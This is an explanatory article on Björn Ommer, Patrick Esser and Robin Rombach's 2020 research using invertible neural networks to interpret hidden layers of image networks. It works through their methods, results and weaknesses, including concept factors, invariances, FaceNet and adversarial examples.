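# Björn Ommer's interpretability research with invertible neural networks

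## Why hidden layers are hard to read, and what an invertible network is

Björn Ommer's interpretability research with invertible neural networks aims to explain what the inner layers of an image network have learned. Ommer, Patrick Esser and Robin Rombach published the two central papers in 2020, when all three worked at Heidelberg University. *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations* (Esser, Rombach and Ommer, 2020) described a network that translates a hidden layer into concepts a person can name, such as colour or animal species, and back again without loss. Later that year, *Making Sense of CNNs* (Rombach, Esser and Ommer, 2020) added a way to show what a layer has learned to ignore. Esser and Rombach share first authorship of both papers, and Ommer is the senior author.

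Part of the money came from a German research project on automated driving called "KI Absicherung", roughly "safeguarding AI". The project ran from July 2019 to June 2022 under Volkswagen's leadership, with Heidelberg University among its 24 partners, according to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving*, a notice from the institute that coordinated the scientific work. The federal government paid €19.2 million of the €41 million budget. The project's leaders wanted a rigorous safety argument for the AI components of a highly automated car, as they write in Fingscheidt, Gottschalk and Houben (2022), *Deep Neural Networks and Data for Automated Driving*, a book that grew out of the project. Carmakers' existing procedures for proving that a part is safe do not carry over easily to machine learning. The project used pedestrian detection as its example, according to fortiss' *KI Absicherung*,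 a project page from another participating institute.

Esser and colleagues describe their motive in similar terms. They argue that people who rely on a network need to know why it makes a prediction and what it has failed to learn, since those gaps determine which data it will get wrong. They therefore call interpretability "a prerequisite for safeguarding AI". The experiments in the two papers, however, use digits, faces, animals, clothing and everyday objects, and neither paper tests a driving application such as pedestrian detection.

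### One concept, many neurons

An image network passes a picture through a series of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new numbers. The list of numbers that an intermediate layer produces for one input is called its hidden representation, z. In ResNet-50, a common image classifier, the layer that Esser and colleagues studied produces 2,048 numbers per picture. The final layer of a classifier is easy to read because training ties each output to a label. The intermediate numbers are harder to interpret because training adjusts them only to make the final answer correct, without assigning a meaning to any of them.

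For some years researchers hoped that individual neurons would have meanings anyway, with one standing for dogs and another for wheels. The best-known attempt to find such meanings was Network Dissection (2017), by David Bau and colleagues. It compared the responses of single filters with outlines that people had drawn around objects, parts and textures. A filter is a small pattern detector that a network applies at every position in the image, and here it plays the role of a neuron. Network Dissection found clear correlations, but a layer has far fewer filters than a complicated scene has concepts, so at least some concepts must rely on combinations of filters.

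Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, compared how well single filters and combinations of filters detect concepts in AlexNet, an early image classifier. They used over 60,000 images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including outlines for 682 of them. For each outlined concept, they found the single filter whose strongest responses (the top 0.5%) best overlapped the outline. They then learned a weight for every filter in the layer and predicted the outline from the weighted sum. On held-out images, the weighted sum did at least as well as the best single filter for 75.7% of these concepts in the last convolutional layer and 91.6% in the first. On the easier task of deciding whether a concept appears in an image, the share was between 85% and 90.2% in every layer.

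Those percentages slightly overstate the advantage of combinations, because a single filter is itself a weighted sum with one non-zero weight. A fairer measure is how many filters can be combined before adding more stops helping. For drawing outlines, performance peaked at 8 filters for materials and object parts, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours, out of 256 in the layer. For recognising that a concept is present, most categories needed about 50. The cases where a single filter did better are weak evidence that single neurons encode concepts. Of 133 such cases on the recognition task in the last convolutional layer, 103 involved concepts with at most 20 positive training images, too few to fit the weights well.

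Filters also serve several concepts at once. About 15% of the first layer's filters were the best single choice for 20 or more concepts on the outlining task. Some of this overlap is unavoidable, because there are more than ten concepts for every filter in that layer. A filter in the last convolutional layer is more convincing evidence, because it responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. It has some meaning, but its activation does not identify which animal is in the picture.

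In this arrangement, called distributed coding, one concept involves many neurons and one neuron takes part in many concepts. Single neurons still carry some meaning. Rombach and colleagues cite a finding by Bau's group that rotating a layer's coordinate axes makes the result harder to interpret, so the original neurons are a better place to look than random directions, but looking at them one at a time is not enough. Fong and Vedaldi described their own method as "limited by its linear nature" and called for non-linear ones. The experiments in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) still use their method as a baseline.

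### What the existing tools could do

By the start of 2020, there were many methods for looking inside a network. Heatmaps mark the regions of an image that matter most for a prediction. Other methods synthesise an image from scratch, adjusting it until a chosen neuron or output class responds as strongly as possible. Esser and colleagues object that both kinds of method start from a fixed set of neurons and look for the inputs that excite them, when under distributed coding that set need not correspond to any concept.

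Attribute vectors correspond more closely to concepts. The vector for beards is the average representation of bearded faces minus the average for beardless faces, and adding it to the representation of a new face should add a beard. This works only if a straight line through the space of representations passes through other valid representations. That is roughly true of generative models that learn to produce images from Gaussian noise, but generally not of a classifier's hidden layer, and earlier researchers who found such vectors in classifiers had to use only aligned images.

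One can also design a network to be readable from the outset, for instance by forcing each filter to respond to one part of an object. The Heidelberg group objects that such constraints usually reduce accuracy, though it cites earlier work for this and does not measure the reduction itself. A more practical problem is that a redesigned network is a different network, so someone who has to vouch for the one already in use learns little from it.

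The method had to leave the original network unchanged, handle non-linear structure, and map changes made in terms of concepts back to the original representation. An invertible neural network (INN) meets all three requirements.

### How an INN works

Most networks discard information. A common operation replaces every negative number with zero, so -1 and -5 produce the same output. An INN contains only operations that a computer can undo exactly, so its input can always be recovered from its output. The output must therefore have as many numbers as the input.

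The INNs in both papers repeat a block of three layers. The important one is the coupling layer, which the group took from Real NVP, a 2016 design by Laurent Dinh and colleagues. It splits its input h into two halves, h₁ and h₂, and updates them in turn:

new h₁ = h₁ · s₁(h₂) + t₁(h₂)

new h₂ = h₂ · s₂(new h₁) + t₂(new h₁)

Here s₁ and s₂ supply scales, and t₁ and t₂ supply shifts. Each half gets its scale and shift from the other half.

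If h = (2, 3) and s₁ and t₁, given the 3, return a scale of 0.5 and a shift of 1, the first entry becomes 2 · 0.5 + 1 = 2, which happens to equal its old value. If s₂ and t₂, given this new 2, then return a scale of 4 and a shift of -1, the second entry becomes 3 · 4 - 1 = 11, and the output is (2, 11).

The inverse starts with (2, 11). The 2 is available, so the inverse can apply s₂ and t₂ to it again. They return 4 and -1, so the original second entry is (11 + 1) / 4 = 3. Applying s₁ and t₁ to that 3 returns 0.5 and 1, so the original first entry is (2 - 1) / 0.5 = 2.

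The inverse evaluates s and t in the ordinary direction, on numbers it already has, and then undoes one multiplication and one addition. Because s and t never have to be inverted themselves, the scales and shifts can come from any network, however complicated, provided no scale is zero. This gives an INN its flexibility. In the 2020 papers, s and t are small fully connected networks.

The other two layers are simpler:

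- The scaling layer, or "actnorm", multiplies each channel by a learned number and adds another. Its starting values give the first training batch a mean of zero and a variance of one. Subtracting and dividing undoes it.
- The shuffling layer reorders the channels according to a random permutation, chosen once and then fixed. Without it, every coupling layer would divide the numbers into the same two groups. Putting them back in order undoes it.

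For a representation of 64 numbers, Esser and colleagues stack twelve of these blocks.

An invertible network loses no information, but that does not make its output readable. The shuffling layer alone is invertible, and a shuffled hidden representation is as hard to read as the original. The meaning has to come from training. The translator (T), the INN at the centre of the first paper, is trained on pairs of images that share a concept.

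### Exact probabilities

That training also relies on an INN's ability to give the exact probability density of any representation. The calculation needs the Jacobian determinant, which measures how much a function stretches or shrinks a small region around a point. In the worked example, updating the first entry multiplies areas by its scale, 0.5, and updating the second multiplies them by 4, so the determinant for the whole layer is 0.5 · 4 = 2. The scales and shifts depend on the other entry, but that dependence only adds off-diagonal terms to each step's matrix, and those terms don't affect the determinant.

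A small patch around (2, 3) thus lands on a patch of twice the area around (2, 11). The same amount of probability now covers twice the space, so the density at (2, 3) must be twice the density at (2, 11). The change-of-variables formula states this in general:

p(z) = p(T(z)) · |det T′(z)|

T(z) is the output of the INN for the representation z, and det T′(z) is the Jacobian determinant at that point. For the outputs, the Heidelberg group chose a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean zero and variance one in every direction. Taking the negative logarithm gives a quantity that training can minimise:

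-log p(z) = ½ ‖T(z)‖² - log |det T′(z)| + constant

The squared-length term is smallest when outputs are near zero, so on its own it would lead the network to squash every representation onto a single point. But squashing drives the determinant towards zero, which makes the other term very large. Training balances the two terms, so typical representations spread out like a bell curve. An output such as (2, 11), eleven standard deviations from the centre in one direction, would be extremely improbable in a trained network.

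Computing this determinant at every training step would be slow for an arbitrary function of 2,048 numbers. In a coupling layer, it is the product of the scales, and the logarithms of successive layers' determinants add up. Running the INN backwards on a random point drawn from the bell curve produces a new representation that resembles those the original network produces.

### Turning representations back into pictures

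A new or altered representation is still a list of numbers. To see it as an image, the group uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image to a short code, and the decoder rebuilds the image from that code. For the face pictures in the second paper, 128 pixels on a side, the encoder reduces 49,152 colour values to 128 numbers. Because the decoder has only the code to work from, training favours codes that keep most of what is visible. A classifier's hidden layer can drop whatever does not help with the label, because the classifier is not trained to rebuild the image.

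Both papers score the resulting images with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A fixed image classifier called Inception processes a set of real images and a set of generated ones. FID is the distance between the two sets, each summarised by the mean and covariance of the classifier's internal features. Lower is better, and zero means that the summaries are identical. Because FID compares sets of images, it doesn't measure whether any individual image is right. A method could score well by producing realistic faces even if it changed the wrong attribute, such as someone's age when the user had asked for a beard.

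## April 2020: translating a hidden layer into separate concepts

Esser and colleagues released their method in April 2020 and presented it that June at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. The method splits the network under study into two sub-networks. E contains the layers up to and including the one of interest, and G contains the later layers. The hidden representation of an image x is z = E(x), and the network's output is G(z). The group divides the output of the translator T into factors. For ColorMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in random colours, one factor represents the digit, another represents the colour, and a residual factor represents everything else, such as the slant of the handwriting.

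To find out what colour does in the network, a user computes z, applies T, puts new numbers in the colour factor, applies the inverse of T and runs G on the result:

x → z = E(x) → T(z) → change one factor → T⁻¹ → z* → G(z*)

If the original network is an autoencoder, G is its decoder and the result is an altered picture. If it is a classifier, the result is a prediction, which may differ from the original one.

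The translation does not affect the original network's accuracy, because the network's weights stay fixed and translating z forwards and then back returns the same z to G. This would also be true if T had random weights, so unchanged accuracy is not evidence that a factor represents the concept it is named after. Showing that requires testing what the factor does.

### Training on pairs

The group defines a concept by pairs of images that share it, such as two pictures of the same animal species. Each pair is labeled with the concept it shares, in this case species, but the invertible network T never receives the concept's value, in this case which species the pictures show.

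The pair loss follows from a simple statistical model. For a single image, this is the same bell curve as before, with all the numbers in T's output independent of each other. For two images that share a concept, the numbers in that concept's factor should have a correlation of 0.9, and all other numbers should have none. If the first image has the value a in the shared factor, the second image's value b is then normal with mean 0.9a and variance 1 - 0.9² = 0.19. (That variance keeps the overall variance of b at 0.81 + 0.19 = 1.) Taking negative logarithms gives the cost of b:

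in the shared factor: ½ (b - 0.9a)² / 0.19

in any other factor: ½ b²

The full loss for a pair sums these terms over all numbers of the second image, adds ½a² for every number of the first, and subtracts log |det T′| for both images. The CVPR paper omits the factors of ½, but Rombach and colleagues include them in their supplement, and they are also in the released code. Without them, T's outputs would settle at a variance of ½ instead of 1.

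If a = 1.0, a partner at b = 0.8 is close to the expected 0.9 and gets a penalty of ½ · 0.01/0.19, or about 0.03. A partner at b = -0.8 gets a penalty of ½ · 2.89/0.19, or about 7.6, so it is roughly 2,000 times less probable under the model. (Without the halves, the two penalties are 0.05 and 15.2.) In a factor that the pair does not share, both values of b get the same penalty of 0.32.

On average, this penalizes putting the wrong information in a factor. Gaze direction, for example, varies freely between two pictures of the same species. If T placed it in the species factor, the two values would be unrelated and the average penalty would be ½ · 1.81/0.19 ≈ 4.8 per number, compared with 0.5 for a feature with a correlation of 0.9. Training therefore fills the species factor with whatever same-species images have most in common.

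A correlation of 1 would make the penalty for any mismatch infinite. Esser and colleagues chose 0.9 to tolerate some badly matched pairs. The training settings they later released use 0.975, which makes the penalty for a typical mismatch about four times as large.

### How many numbers each concept gets

T's output has a fixed length, so a larger factor for one concept leaves less room for the others. To choose the sizes, the group compares the original representations of paired images. For each of the N numbers in z, it computes the correlation between the first and second image across all pairs that share concept F. The sum of these correlations is the concept's score, s_F, and the residual factor gets the maximum score, N. Each factor then receives a share of the N numbers in proportion to the exponential of its score:

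N_F = N · exp(s_F) / Σ exp(s_k), rounded down

For two networks trained on ColorMNIST, each with a 64-number representation, the sizes were:

| Network | Digit | Colour | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, in the paper | 12 | 19 | 33 |
| Autoencoder, in the released code | 13 | 17 | 34 |
| Digit classifier, in both | 22 | 11 | 31 |

The colour factor is smaller in the digit classifier than in the autoencoder, as one would expect, because the classifier can ignore colour while the autoencoder has to reproduce it.

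However, the printed formula cannot produce these sizes. With an average correlation of 0.45, a concept would score about 29 and the residual 64, so the concept's share would round to zero after exponentiation. The sizes do fit if the correlations are averaged instead of summed and the residual's score is 1. The autoencoder's scores are then about 0 for digit and 0.45 for colour. The code that Esser and colleagues released does use an average, dividing the summed covariances by the summed variances, and sets the residual's score to 1.

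With averaged scores, the sizes mean less than they appear to. A concept with no correlation scores 0, and because exp(0) = 1, it still gets 11 or 12 of the 64 numbers. The classifier's 11 numbers for colour are therefore the minimum and don't show that it kept any colour. The autoencoder's 12 numbers for the digit are also about the minimum, yet this network must have kept the digit, since it can redraw it. The score is low whenever same-digit images share only a small part of their variation, or share it non-linearly. It is a rough guide for allocating space but a poor test of what a layer contains. The released settings use the estimates only for the classifier. For the autoencoders, the code cuts the 64 numbers into nearly equal blocks.

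### Two sketches, or no labels at all

Collecting thousands of pairs for every concept is laborious, so the group also lets users generate pairs from two sketches that differ in the concept, such as one made of round curves and one made of angular lines. A style-transfer network redraws every training image in the style of each sketch. The original and its two versions form three pairs that differ in roundness and agree in most other respects. The loss works in reverse for these pairs, with a correlation of 0.9 in every factor except roundness.

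This method needs two sketches instead of thousands of labels, but it limits the user to concepts that style transfer can change. These include curves and textures, but probably not an animal's species. The factor will also capture any other difference between the sketches, such as thicker lines in one of them.

T can also learn without any pairs. Training then minimises only -log p(z) for single images, which pushes all the output numbers towards independence, and the user interprets them after training. The group showed that with this variant, a straight line between two points in T's output space decodes to a series of plausible images, whereas a straight line between two of the autoencoder's own codes produces images that look like double exposures.

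The unsupervised variant also turns an ordinary autoencoder into an image generator. One draws random numbers from the bell curve, applies the inverse of T and decodes the result. The group measured the quality of 10,000 such images per dataset with FID, averaged over three runs. It compared the results with published scores for TwoStageVAE, a 2019 autoencoder method by Bin Dai and David Wipf, and for several generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train an image generator against a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones.

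| Dataset | Autoencoder with T | TwoStageVAE | Best GAN listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 6.4 | 12.6 | 6.7 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 16.0 | 29.3 | 21.5 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 45.7 | 72.9 | 55.2 |
| CelebA (faces) | 20.2 | 44.4 | 30.3 |

These were strong results for 2020, though the comparison does not isolate T's effect. The group trained its autoencoder with a GAN-style second network, and Esser and colleagues credit the improvement partly to that combination. They later changed how the second network trains, and the CIFAR-10 score in their released code fell from 45.7 to 38.7. Good samples show that T has learned the overall distribution of z, but they are no evidence that any factor matches a concept.

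### Swapping factors between pictures

Esser and colleagues tested the concepts more directly by swapping factors between images. They trained an autoencoder on AnimalFaces, and then an invertible network T with two factors, species and residual. They combined the species factor of one picture with the residual factor of another and decoded the result. The new animals belonged to the first picture's species and looked in the same direction as the animal in the second.

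Animal faces are roughly aligned, which makes the task easier. The group therefore repeated the experiment on DeepFashion, which shows clothed people in many poses. Swapping the appearance factor put one person's clothes on a figure in another person's pose. On ColorMNIST, T had three factors (digit, colour and residual), and the group could swap each one separately.

The pictures are convincing, but the paper gives no success rate for the swaps. Running a separate species classifier on thousands of swapped images could have shown how often the species changed as intended. Without that figure, readers have to judge from a few grids of examples.

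### Testing what a classifier responds to

For classifiers, the group measured how much each factor affected the prediction. It started from a real image and changed one factor in small random steps, pulling it towards the centre of the bell curve to keep its values plausible. After each step, it translated the factors back into hidden-layer values and ran the rest of the classifier.

The first network tested was a ColorMNIST digit classifier with about 97% accuracy. T worked on the 64 numbers just before the classifier's final layer. Drift in the digit factor repeatedly changed the predicted digit, while drift in the colour factor hardly affected the predictions or their probabilities.

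The second was a ResNet-50 trained to recognise the species in AnimalFaces. Here T had factors for greyscale value, roundness (the softness of contours) and the residual. Changing the greyscale value made little difference, while changing the roundness often altered the predicted species. The group concluded that this classifier relies to some degree on the shape of contours.

The positive results are more informative because the original G makes every prediction. A changed prediction therefore shows that the classifier uses the information in that factor, even if the factor is mislabelled. The colour result is harder to interpret because the test cannot distinguish a layer that carries unused colour information from one that has lost it. If the classifier had discarded colour before this layer, z would contain no colour for T to find, and the 11 numbers of the colour factor would hold something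 else that does not affect the predicted digit.

### Beards and gender

T's training assumes that concepts are independent. This is true of ColorMNIST, because its makers assigned the colours at random, but not of CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, because almost none of the women in it have beards.

To add beards to faces, the group computed an attribute vector, again as a difference between two averages, in the output space of the unsupervised T. When it moved four faces along this vector, the gender changed along with the beard in three of them. Esser and colleagues attribute this to the correlation between beards and gender in the data.

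The averaging alone could produce this effect. Nearly all the bearded faces are men's and many of the beardless ones are women's, so the two averages differ in gender as well as in beard. The direction from one average to the other would therefore mix gender and beard even if T had a perfect separate factor for each. A T that the group trained with pairs on CelebA gives better evidence. In a plot of two of its factors, the corner for women with beards was empty, whereas independent factors would have filled it.

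Theory predicts this difficulty. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* that when the true concepts are correlated and a model assumes independent factors, the model can fit the data perfectly only if its factors mix the concepts. Training for the best fit therefore works against separating them. For example, a model with separate, independent factors for beards and gender would generate many bearded women, although the data contain hardly any.

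Träuble and colleagues also tested this on autoencoders that learn without labels. In one dataset of simple 3D scenes, they made an object's size correlate strongly with the viewing angle and trained 180 models. Even the model with the best disentanglement score mixed size and angle in two of its factors. In their experiments, pairs of images or a small number of labels used after training could resolve such mixtures.

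The CelebA pairs in the code that Esser and colleagues released are less helpful in this respect. For each face, the code picks a random partner with the same beard label. Two bearded faces almost always belong to men, so these pairs also share gender and do less to keep it out of the beard factor. Pairs that include bearded women would counter this, but there are too few of them.

### Can the data determine the factors?

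The unsupervised variant can mix concepts even when they are independent. Suppose T has found one number for smiling and another for the direction of the light, both following the bell curve. Replacing them with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2, rotates the pair by 45 degrees (plus a reflection). This changes neither the squared length nor the size of the determinant, so the loss stays the same. Both new numbers mix smiling with lighting, but training doesn't favour the original pair over them.

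Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this holds for any distribution with independent factors. For every set of cleanly separated factors, infinitely many thoroughly mixed sets fit the same images equally well, so a model can reliably learn the separated set only if its design has a bias that suits the data. They also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. The random seed and training settings mattered more than the method, and they found no way to identify the good models without labels. Their models were not INNs, but the proof does not depend on the type of network. By August 2020, Rombach and colleagues had cited this work and accepted that meaningful factors cannot be found reliably without supervision.

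Pairs improve the situation. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, proved that pairs can determine the factors completely, apart from their order and the scale of each one, even if nobody records which concepts a pair shares. The conditions are strict:

- The concepts are continuous and independent.
- Each pair matches exactly in some of them, and the number of matches is known and fixed.
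- For every concept, two pairs can have that concept as their only shared match in common.
- There is unlimited data, and the image determines all the concepts.

The Heidelberg pairs carry more information, since each is labeled with the concept its two images share. But they don't meet these conditions, because digit classes are not continuous, beards and gender are not independent, and no pair shares the residual.

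Without residual pairs, training doesn't guarantee that changing the digit factor changes only the digit. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, divide disentanglement into two properties. A digit factor is consistent if the digit never changes while the factor stays fixed, and restrictive if changing the factor changes only the digit. They show that neither property implies the other, although consistency for every factor, including the residual, would give both.

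Pairs that share a digit promote consistency, but the pair loss doesn't guarantee restrictiveness. Suppose two numbers in the residual describe the slant and thickness of the handwriting, and T rotates them by an angle that depends on the digit. The rotation preserves squared lengths and determinants, so the loss stays the same. The digit factor still contains only the digit, but changing a 1 to a 7 while holding the residual fixed would now also change the slant and thickness.

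Pairs that differ in only one concept would remove this freedom, because the residual would have to stay the same when the digit changes. The two-sketch method produces pairs that approximately meet this condition. The loss function that Esser and colleagues released accepts both types of pairs, but the accompanying data code for digits and faces generates only pairs that share a concept.

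## May to August 2020: recovering what a network has learned to ignore

The translator T only rearranges the information in a layer, so it cannot recover what the layer has lost. In August 2020, at the European computer vision conference ECCV, Rombach and colleagues presented a way to show what is missing. They call the missing information the network's invariances, v, because changing it does not change z.

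### Splitting a picture's code

The method needs a second description of each picture that keeps nearly all of its information, and for this the group uses an autoencoder's code, c (z̄ in the paper). The group trains the autoencoder without the network under study, so the same autoencoder works for every layer and every network that the user wants to compare on those pictures.

The next step is to train a conditional INN, t, which takes in the code and the hidden representation z of the same picture:

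v = t(c; z) and, in reverse, c = t⁻¹(v; z)

For any fixed z, t is invertible. It consists of the same blocks as T, except that a small network first condenses z into a summary, and every coupling layer uses this summary when it computes its scales and shifts. Training minimises the same kind of loss as before, while the autoencoder and the original network stay fixed:

-log p(c | z) = ½ ‖t(c; z)‖² - log |det t′(c; z)| + constant

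Suppose the code has two numbers, one for a digit's shape and one for its colour, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The layer keeps shape and discards colour. For one picture, z implies that the shape number is 1.0, give or take 0.1, and the actual code is (1.1, -0.8). A well-trained t subtracts the prediction and divides by 0.1, which turns the shape number into 1. It cannot predict the colour from z, so it leaves -0.8 unchanged, and v = (1, -0.8).

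Dividing by 0.1 stretches space tenfold, so the loss is ½(1 + 0.64) - log 10, or about -1.5. If t ignored z and left both numbers unchanged, the loss would be ½(1.21 + 0.64), or about 0.9. Training therefore leads t to use any information z contains about the picture.

To see what the layer discarded, the user holds z fixed, draws a new v from the bell curve, applies t⁻¹ and decodes the result. If v = (-0.5, 1.2), the new code is (0.95, 1.2), which decodes to almost the same shape in a different colour. The layer kept the features that stay constant over many samples and discarded those that vary.

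v always has as many numbers as c, even if the layer has discarded very little. In that case, changing v barely changes the picture. The encoder also adds a little random noise to each code. Without it, t could predict some codes perfectly, and the loss could fall without limit.

Samples show what varies, but the user still has to describe it. The group therefore trains T (e in this paper) on the autoencoder's codes, using the pair loss from the first paper. T can now have a factor for a concept that the layer has discarded, because the code still contains that concept.

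### One reconstruction or many

Dosovitskiy and Brox had already trained a network to reconstruct images from a layer of AlexNet in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016). The network produced one image per representation, although many may fit, and they left this problem open. They explained that adding random noise to the input would not have helped, because nothing in their loss would have made the network use it. The training data also contained only one image for each representation.

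The conditional INN also has only one picture per representation, but its loss penalises overconfidence. If t in the example had predicted a colour of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the true value of -0.8 would have been eight standard deviations away. That error would have added about 32 to the loss, while the narrower spread would have reduced it by only 2.3.

Nash, Kushman and Williams (2018), in *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models*, had already used this kind of loss to sample many pictures per representation, with a model that generates them pixel by pixel. For a classifier of everyday objects, samples from deeper layers varied more, but they kept the original colours at least as far as the layer before the class scores. For a digit classifier, even the class scores preserved the style and orientation of the handwriting. The Heidelberg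 method's main advance is that v is explicit, so a user can compute v for a particular picture and combine it with a different z. It also needs less computation because it works with short codes instead of raw pixels.

Rombach and colleagues compared their samples from AlexNet with those of Dosovitskiy and Brox's method, which they rebuilt using their own decoder. They trained both on animal pictures and scored them with FID:

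| AlexNet layer | Conditional INN | Dosovitskiy and Brox, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| conv5 (last convolutional layer) | 23.6 ± 0.5 | 25.2 |
| fc6 | 24.3 ± 0.7 | 24.9 |
| fc7 | 24.9 ± 0.4 | 27.2 |
| fc8 (class scores) | 26.4 ± 0.4 | 36.1 |
| Output (class probabilities) | 27.4 ± 0.3 | 352.6 |

The conditional INN's scores barely worsen with depth, but its lead at fc6 is within the margin of error. The score of 352.6 is probably due to a failure of the rebuilt version, since Dosovitskiy and Brox reported that their own reconstructions from class probabilities recovered a good deal of texture, colour and position.

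FID also doesn't measure whether the network maps a sample back to roughly the same z, which is a more serious gap because a sample illustrates an invariance only if it does. One can check this by running the sample through AlexNet again, as Dosovitskiy and Brox did with their reconstructions in 2016. They measured the distance between the original features and the reconstruction's features as a percentage of the average distance between two different test pictures, and got 37% at conv5, 48% at fc6, 45% at fc7 and 29% at fc8. An older method, which searches directly for an image with matching features, achieved 9% to 19%, but its pictures looked much less natural.

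Rombach and colleagues do not report this distance for their samples. The loss discourages samples that do not depend on z, but the only evidence that it worked for AlexNet is example pictures.

### Faces and glasses

FaceNet, a face recognition network, turns a face into 512 numbers so that pictures of the same person end up close together. For each of 100 faces, the group drew 250 samples at several of FaceNet's layers and measured how much the pixels varied. The variation grew roughly exponentially with depth. Samples from deeper layers varied more in pose, as they should for a network that has to recognise people from any angle. But glasses remained visible in the samples from every layer, so the group concluded that FaceNet treats them as part of a person's identity.

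In a second experiment, Rombach and colleagues used T to swap one factor at a time between CelebA faces and measured how far each swap moved FaceNet's output. The average distance was 1.061 for gender, 1.000 for glasses, 0.874 for age, 0.872 for hair colour, 0.833 for smiling and 0.803 for beards. They took the figure for glasses as a sign that FaceNet may fail to recognise people who put glasses on.

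The ranking supports their reading of the samples, but the distances are hard to judge because every edited face has passed through the autoencoder, which alters it slightly even without a swapped factor. The paper gives no distance for faces that were reconstructed without edits, so much of the 0.833 measured for a smile could be reconstruction error. The group also did not test whether FaceNet fails to match photographs of the same person with and without glasses.

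FaceNet's invariances were less specific to human faces than one might expect. When the group trained t on animal faces without changing FaceNet, even samples from the last layer resembled the original animal to some extent.

### Watching a classifier lose colour

The new method can, at least in principle, distinguish a digit classifier that has discarded colour from one that retains it without using it, which the first paper's experiments could not do. The group trained SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, on a version of ColorMNIST in which the digit and the background each have a random colour. They saved 20 copies of the network between the start of training and step 40,000, and trained a separate t for each. Each t had factors for the digit, the foreground colour and the background colour.

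Rombach and colleagues measured how much of a concept z captures by holding v fixed, using the z of many pictures, and calculating the resulting variance in each factor as a share of its total variance. Between steps 4,000 and 36,000, the share for the digit rose from 2.57% to 36.08%, while the share for background colour fell from 38.44% to 2.76%.

Before any training, z mostly reflected the background colour, which makes sense because colour is directly in the pixel values and most pixels belong to the background. The biggest change came between steps 10,000 and 15,000. The layer under study comes before the final classification layer, so the results suggest that SqueezeNet discards the colours before that final layer, although it could have kept them and left the final layer to ignore them.

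The 36% for the digit does not measure how often the classifier recognizes the digit. The digit factor is a block of several numbers, which can vary between two pictures of the same digit, so the figure can look low even though samples at step 36,000 keep the digit of the original picture.

Holding v fixed also creates a problem, because the loss does not ensure that the same v means the same thing for different pictures. Suppose z records only whether a digit is odd or even, and colour is unrelated to that. t could set v to the colour number for even digits and to its negative for odd ones. The colour number and its negative follow the same bell curve, so the loss is the same as if t used the colour number for every digit. But with v fixed at 1, switching from an even digit to an odd one changes the decoded colour from 1 to -1. The measure would attribute all the variation in colour to z,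 which contains no information about it.

If t is otherwise accurate, this effect can only inflate the share attributed to z, so the low final figure for colour is more trustworthy than the rise for the digit. An inaccurate t can cause the opposite error, because anything in z that t fails to use looks as if the network had discarded it. Nash and colleagues show that a loss of this kind overestimates the true uncertainty about a picture by an amount that depends on how far the model is from the true distribution. Some of the apparent gain in digit information could come from SqueezeNet arranging that information so that t can use it more easily.

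### Attacks and textures

An adversarial attack changes a classifier's answer by altering a picture so slightly that people hardly notice. In one example, ResNet-101 classified a Siamese cat correctly but labelled the attacked version a mountain lion. To show where in the network the change happened, the group computed v from the original picture and z from the attacked one, combined them with t⁻¹ and decoded the result. Reconstructions from deeper layers looked more like the attack's target.

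Rombach and colleagues also measured how much of the code's variance came from v, this time holding z fixed, which avoids the problem with matching v across pictures. They report 11.82% for the input, 7.22% for a convolutional layer, 49.59% for a later fully connected stage and 84.77% for the class scores. They conclude that growing invariance makes a network vulnerable to attack, but four points from one network are weak evidence for that. Deeper layers are also closer to the output that the attack is meant to change, so one would expect them to change more anyway.

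The first two figures indicate the size of the method's error. For "Input", t receives the picture itself, and a convolutional layer cannot contain more information about a picture than the picture does. The share from v should therefore be at least as high for the convolutional layer as for the input, but it is 4.6 points lower. This gap is far larger than the reported margins of ±0.52 and ±0.16. An error of this size is still too small to explain the rise to 84.77%.

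Another experiment examined a 2018 hypothesis by Robert Geirhos and colleagues that classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, rely mainly on texture. The group compared a standard ResNet-50 with one trained on stylised pictures, in which texture is not a useful clue. From the standard network's representation of a patch of texture, the group could generate pictures of the matching object, but not from its representation of a stylised picture that lacked the object's usual texture. The representation of the network trained on stylised pictures preserved shape, and the group could even use it to turn sketches into realistic pictures.

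These results are consistent with the hypothesis, but the pictures may be clearer than the representations. The decoder was BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories. It tends to produce a recognisable object even when the representation is vague, so a clear picture of a dog doesn't prove that the classifier represented a dog clearly.

### Did the model learn that gender causes beards?

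In the paper's supplement, the group edited CelebA faces by swapping factors and compared the results with those of StarGAN, a network designed to change facial attributes. The group's edits had better FID scores for all six attributes. They also changed related features together. Changing gender also changed hair length, and increasing age made hair thin and white. Swapping the beard factor had no effect on women's faces. Rombach and colleagues suggest that their model has "learned the correct causal structure (as present in the data)", in which gender causes beards and not the reverse.

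Correlations alone cannot support this. A set of 100 faces might contain 50 women without beards, 30 men without beards and 20 men with beards. One model could set the gender first, with even odds, and then give 40% of the men a beard. Another could set the beard first, giving one to 20% of the faces, and then make every bearded person a man and 62.5% of the others women. Both models produce the same mix of faces, although they reverse cause and effect.

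The models differ only if someone intervenes. Kocaoglu, Snyder and colleagues (2017) give the example of moustaches in *CausalGAN*. Selecting the people in a dataset who have moustaches yields only men. If gender causes moustaches, giving people moustaches regardless of gender yields women with moustaches too. The researchers note that the true causal structure generally can't be identified without experiments or further assumptions, and they supply it to their model by hand. Their generator could draw women with moustaches, a combination absent from its training data.

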